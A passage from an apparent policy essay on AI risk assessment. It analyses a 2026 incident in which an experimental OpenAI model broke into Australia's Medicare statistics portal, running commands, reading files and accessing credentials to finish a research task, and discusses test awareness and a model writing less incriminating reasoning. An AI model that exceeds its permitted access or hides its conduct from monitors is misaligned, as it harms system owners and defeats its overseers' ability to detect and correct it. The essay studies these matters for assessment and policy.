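One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from records of real use, but that was in April, before either Astra model came out. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers and found about half as many serious problems as with Sol. However, it identified these problems by examining the model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the improvement could therefore be in what Astra writes rather than what it does.

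Test awareness weakens the evidence for good behaviour more than the evidence for dangerous ability. A model that recognises a test can hold back from an attack it would otherwise make, or pretend that it can't make one. But it can't successfully fake a break-in at Zero Energy, because AISI can check whether it obtained the administrator's credentials.

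## How the choice of framing changes a risk assessment

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files, without being asked, on a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An assessor could treat this as the act of an agent with motives, as a capability without adequate limits, or as a failure by the company that ran the model.

### What happened at the Medicare portal

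OpenAI had given the model a research task during internal training and evaluation. The task, as News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) explains, was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the model lacked the safeguards a public model usually has. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that holds totals rather than patients' records.

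The model found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. In its first email to the Australian authorities, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but it later said the model had done so. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model opened individual patients' records. OpenAI also found unauthorised activity at three other Australian organisations.

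OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, using an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff began investigating about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

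### The breach as the act of an agent

An assessor who sees the model as an agent with motives will ask what it was trying to do. They will want its written reasoning, a record of what it did each time it could not get the data, and any sign that it hid its actions.

The known facts fit the simple goal of finishing the task. The model went from one likely source of health statistics to another. A spy would have been more likely to look for personal records or leave a way back in, and OpenAI reported no evidence of either. The test file doesn't settle the question, because a model checking what it could do and an intruder preparing to return might both start with such a file.

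An assessor also can't infer from one breach how often the model behaves like this. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Suppose four of them ended in a break-in at an Australian agency. The break-in rate would be 0.0004% if a million runs had involved data the model couldn't reach by permitted means, but 20% if only 20 had. To estimate the rate, the assessor needs the number of runs with that obstacle, not just the total.

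The natural remedy is to train the model to stop and report when it can't get what it needs, then test it with more blocked sources. But an assessor who focuses on motives may never ask who connected the model to the internet, or why nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for almost eight weeks. This focus can also make the model look like the culprit, although it can't pay a fine or repair a server.

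### The breach as a capability without adequate limits

Other assessors will ask what the model could do, what it could reach, and what should have stopped it. In June, OpenAI let a model without the usual safeguards reach government websites, and the portal's server accepted instructions it should have rejected, so Services Australia shares the responsibility. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said investigators would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

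Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. If he is right, an assessor who looked only for the most advanced hacking skills could have missed the danger, because a model without those skills can still be dangerous if it can reach thousands of poorly defended targets.

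The remedies here are to repair the portal, restrict the model's access, and monitor it. Kwon said an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had become faster at detecting break-ins, but it hadn't prevented this one.

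Stephen Casper, a public policy researcher at Harvard, told Scientific American after the Hugging Face attack that developers should routinely monitor an agent's full sequence of actions, not just each step. In the Medicare case, requesting a report, listing some files and reading a settings file might each have looked ordinary on its own.

Restricting the model's access doesn't change how it tends to behave. If OpenAI restricted this model's access during training and later released it, customers could run it on networks that OpenAI doesn't control. An assessor who was satisfied with the restrictions might not consider what the model would do on those networks.

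### The breach as a company's failure

An assessor who blames the company will read emails and approvals rather than the model's reasoning. They will ask who allowed the internet access and why OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach to tell Services Australia.

Kwon's answer to the inquiry is a rare example of a framing that changed what people did. He said that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, so the email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for such reports. If the staff had thought of it as their company breaking into a government computer, they would probably have called someone senior. This is an executive's explanation of a mistake, so it may be too favorable to the company, but it fits what the staff did.

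The remedies are mostly legal. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists several, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI because they had received no formal report of a crime.

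A company can report every breach on time and still run models that break into computer systems. To decide whether OpenAI took reasonable steps, a court must also know what the company could have foreseen, which depends on what its models were able and inclined to do. The Medicare breach came about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had less warning in June than it would have had in August.

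Blaming the company can also make a rival look better than the evidence supports. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. Better management could explain this, but so could different models or fewer runs with internet access.

| | Agent with motives | Capability without adequate limits | Company's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
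| Main evidence | The model's reasoning and its response to obstacles | Its skill, its access and the flaw in the portal | Emails, approvals and dates |
| Who seems responsible | The model, or those who trained it | OpenAI and Services Australia | OpenAI's managers |
| Remedy | Retraining, and tests with blocked sources | Restricted access, monitoring and repairs | Reporting duties and penalties |
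| What the assessor may miss | Poor access controls and oversight | Habits that persist when access changes | Technical causes |

All three assessors need a detailed record of what the model did, and OpenAI holds most of that record. All three would also want OpenAI to monitor models during training, whether to learn how they tend to behave, to stop them in time, or to notify the victim. None of them should treat the limited damage as proof that the risk is small. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

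### Whether humanlike language moves responsibility

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that humanlike language draws attention away from the people behind a system. If a law says that "AI makes a decision", readers may overlook the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds and acted on the output. This can benefit companies, because responsibility seems less clear when a system "decided" than when a firm deployed a product with known faults.

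Brookings recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for AI systems, and keep "decide" for people and institutions. It also recommends that laws name the people or firms involved. For example, a law or its guidance could replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor runs the face-matching program, who developed it, and how close a match has to be.

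*The 'War Games' Problem*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, similarly criticizes headlines that say AI agents have "gone rogue", because they suggest that the companies could have done little to prevent this. Its author, a scholar of technology law and ethics, argues that software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will predictably try every option. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a game on a military computer that can launch real missiles.

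The Australian government's response is a partial counterexample. In its press release, the government blamed "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" websites, but it also promised penalties for companies. The proposed offence refers to a model that "engages in harmful conduct" but makes the developer liable, much as an owner can be held responsible when their dog bites someone.

The verbs Brookings prefers fit a program that scores loan applications better than they fit an agent, since none of them describes breaking into a server. Brookings is right that people choose a system's objectives, but OpenAI chose only the research question, and OpenAI says it didn't intend its model to break into the portal.

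Avoiding humanlike language altogether could also hide a system's stable tendencies. If a report says only that OpenAI set up a research tool badly, readers won't learn that the tool may look for ways around obstacles. Clear limits don't always prevent this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways for OpenAI's agents to complete their tasks in July. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, a clear ban on internet access cut its attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%. That large drop supports the legal scholar's point about stating limits, although the remaining attacks support Hobbhahn's.

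An assessor can report those percentages without saying that Astra wanted anything. Brookings asks for descriptions that people can test, such as a rate of attacks under stated conditions. The objection would apply to refusing to discuss what systems tend to do, but Brookings doesn't recommend that.

Finding a tendency requires many incidents, so the assessment again depends on what companies report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic may publish more than OpenAI, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

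In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. If companies disclose only break-ins, outsiders can't see the smaller oversteps that might have been warnings.

### Experiments on wording

Experiments on whether humanlike words change people's judgements have had mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, only some of which used humanlike terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike terms. The combination of product type and kind of humanlike language seemed to matter more than humanlike language alone.

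Markus Langer and colleagues found in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022) that the name given to a decision-making system affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. Their two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, tested labels rather than humanlike verbs.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues came closest to testing the claim about responsibility in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They described the AI used to make an artwork either as a tool or as an agent. The wording affected how humanlike people thought the AI was and how they divided responsibility among those involved. However, the study was about credit for art, and its findings may not apply to blame for a cyberattack.

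These experiments measured trust, responsibility and impressions of the technology, not how likely people thought a disaster was, so they can't show whether calling a system "rogue" makes readers overestimate the danger. Brookings also cites evidence that realistic voices and named personas increase trust, but those are product features rather than wording in a law or headline.

### Whether beliefs about intelligence determine policy

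Oldenburg and colleagues trace disagreements about regulation to different views of intelligence, not just different wording. In their account, realists, who regard intelligence as one capacity, tend to fear superintelligence and support rules based on a system's general capability, whatever people use it for. These rules might include licences for the most capable models and international safety standards. Pluralists, who see many separate capacities, worry more about particular harms, such as biased software in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. They tend to favour different rules for different applications and more public participation in making them.

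A risk assessment plausibly depends on whether one capacity underlies everything a system does. If it does, a system with more of that capacity could be more dangerous in everything it does, so it makes sense to regulate that capacity. If abilities are separate, limiting one may not limit the others.

Oldenburg and colleagues infer what researchers believe from their methods and interpretations, without surveying them. If we call someone a realist because they fear superintelligence, we can't use that person as evidence that realists fear it. Their paper also cites the same work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues both for the realist approach to regulation and as an example of combining concern about superintelligence with concern about harm to society. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the boundaries aren't clear-cut.

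Prominent people who fear superintelligence don't fit the pattern neatly. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence has a single scale, and Bostrom doubts that a single score would tell us much. Their fears depend on whether AI will exceed us in the abilities that bring power. Someone can therefore reject the single scale and still regard superintelligence as the main danger. This doesn't completely refute the claim about realists, because a realist can believe in one underlying process without thinking that every system fits in a single ranking.

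Developers' safety policies also mix the two approaches. OpenAI rates a model separately on cyberattacks, biology and self-improvement, as a pluralist would, but it does so before anyone has chosen an application.

### Rules by model and rules by use

Oldenburg and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as an example of regulation by application, but they rely on an analysis from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 does regulate many systems according to their use. Software that ranks job applicants faces much stricter rules than a spam filter, regardless of which is more capable. But the Act also has rules for general-purpose models that apply however customers use them, and it uses a compute threshold as a rough way to identify the most capable of these models.

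The Medicare breach would have been difficult to prevent with rules about use alone. Looking up spending on skin medicines is a harmless task, and OpenAI hadn't released the model for any purpose. The duties Australia is considering apply mostly to developers and their models. They include security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluation, and rapid notification of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Albanese didn't directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated it.

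Rules about use work better when the harm comes from how an organisation relies on a system. Suppose a welfare office uses a simple scoring program to decide whom to investigate for fraud, and the program gives high scores to people who have moved house often. The program would not look alarming on a test of general capability. The office chose the score that triggers an investigation, and it could change that score or have someone check each case first. A realist and a pluralist could both support regulating the welfare office's use of the program and OpenAI's training of its models, because each organisation can prevent the harm in its own case.
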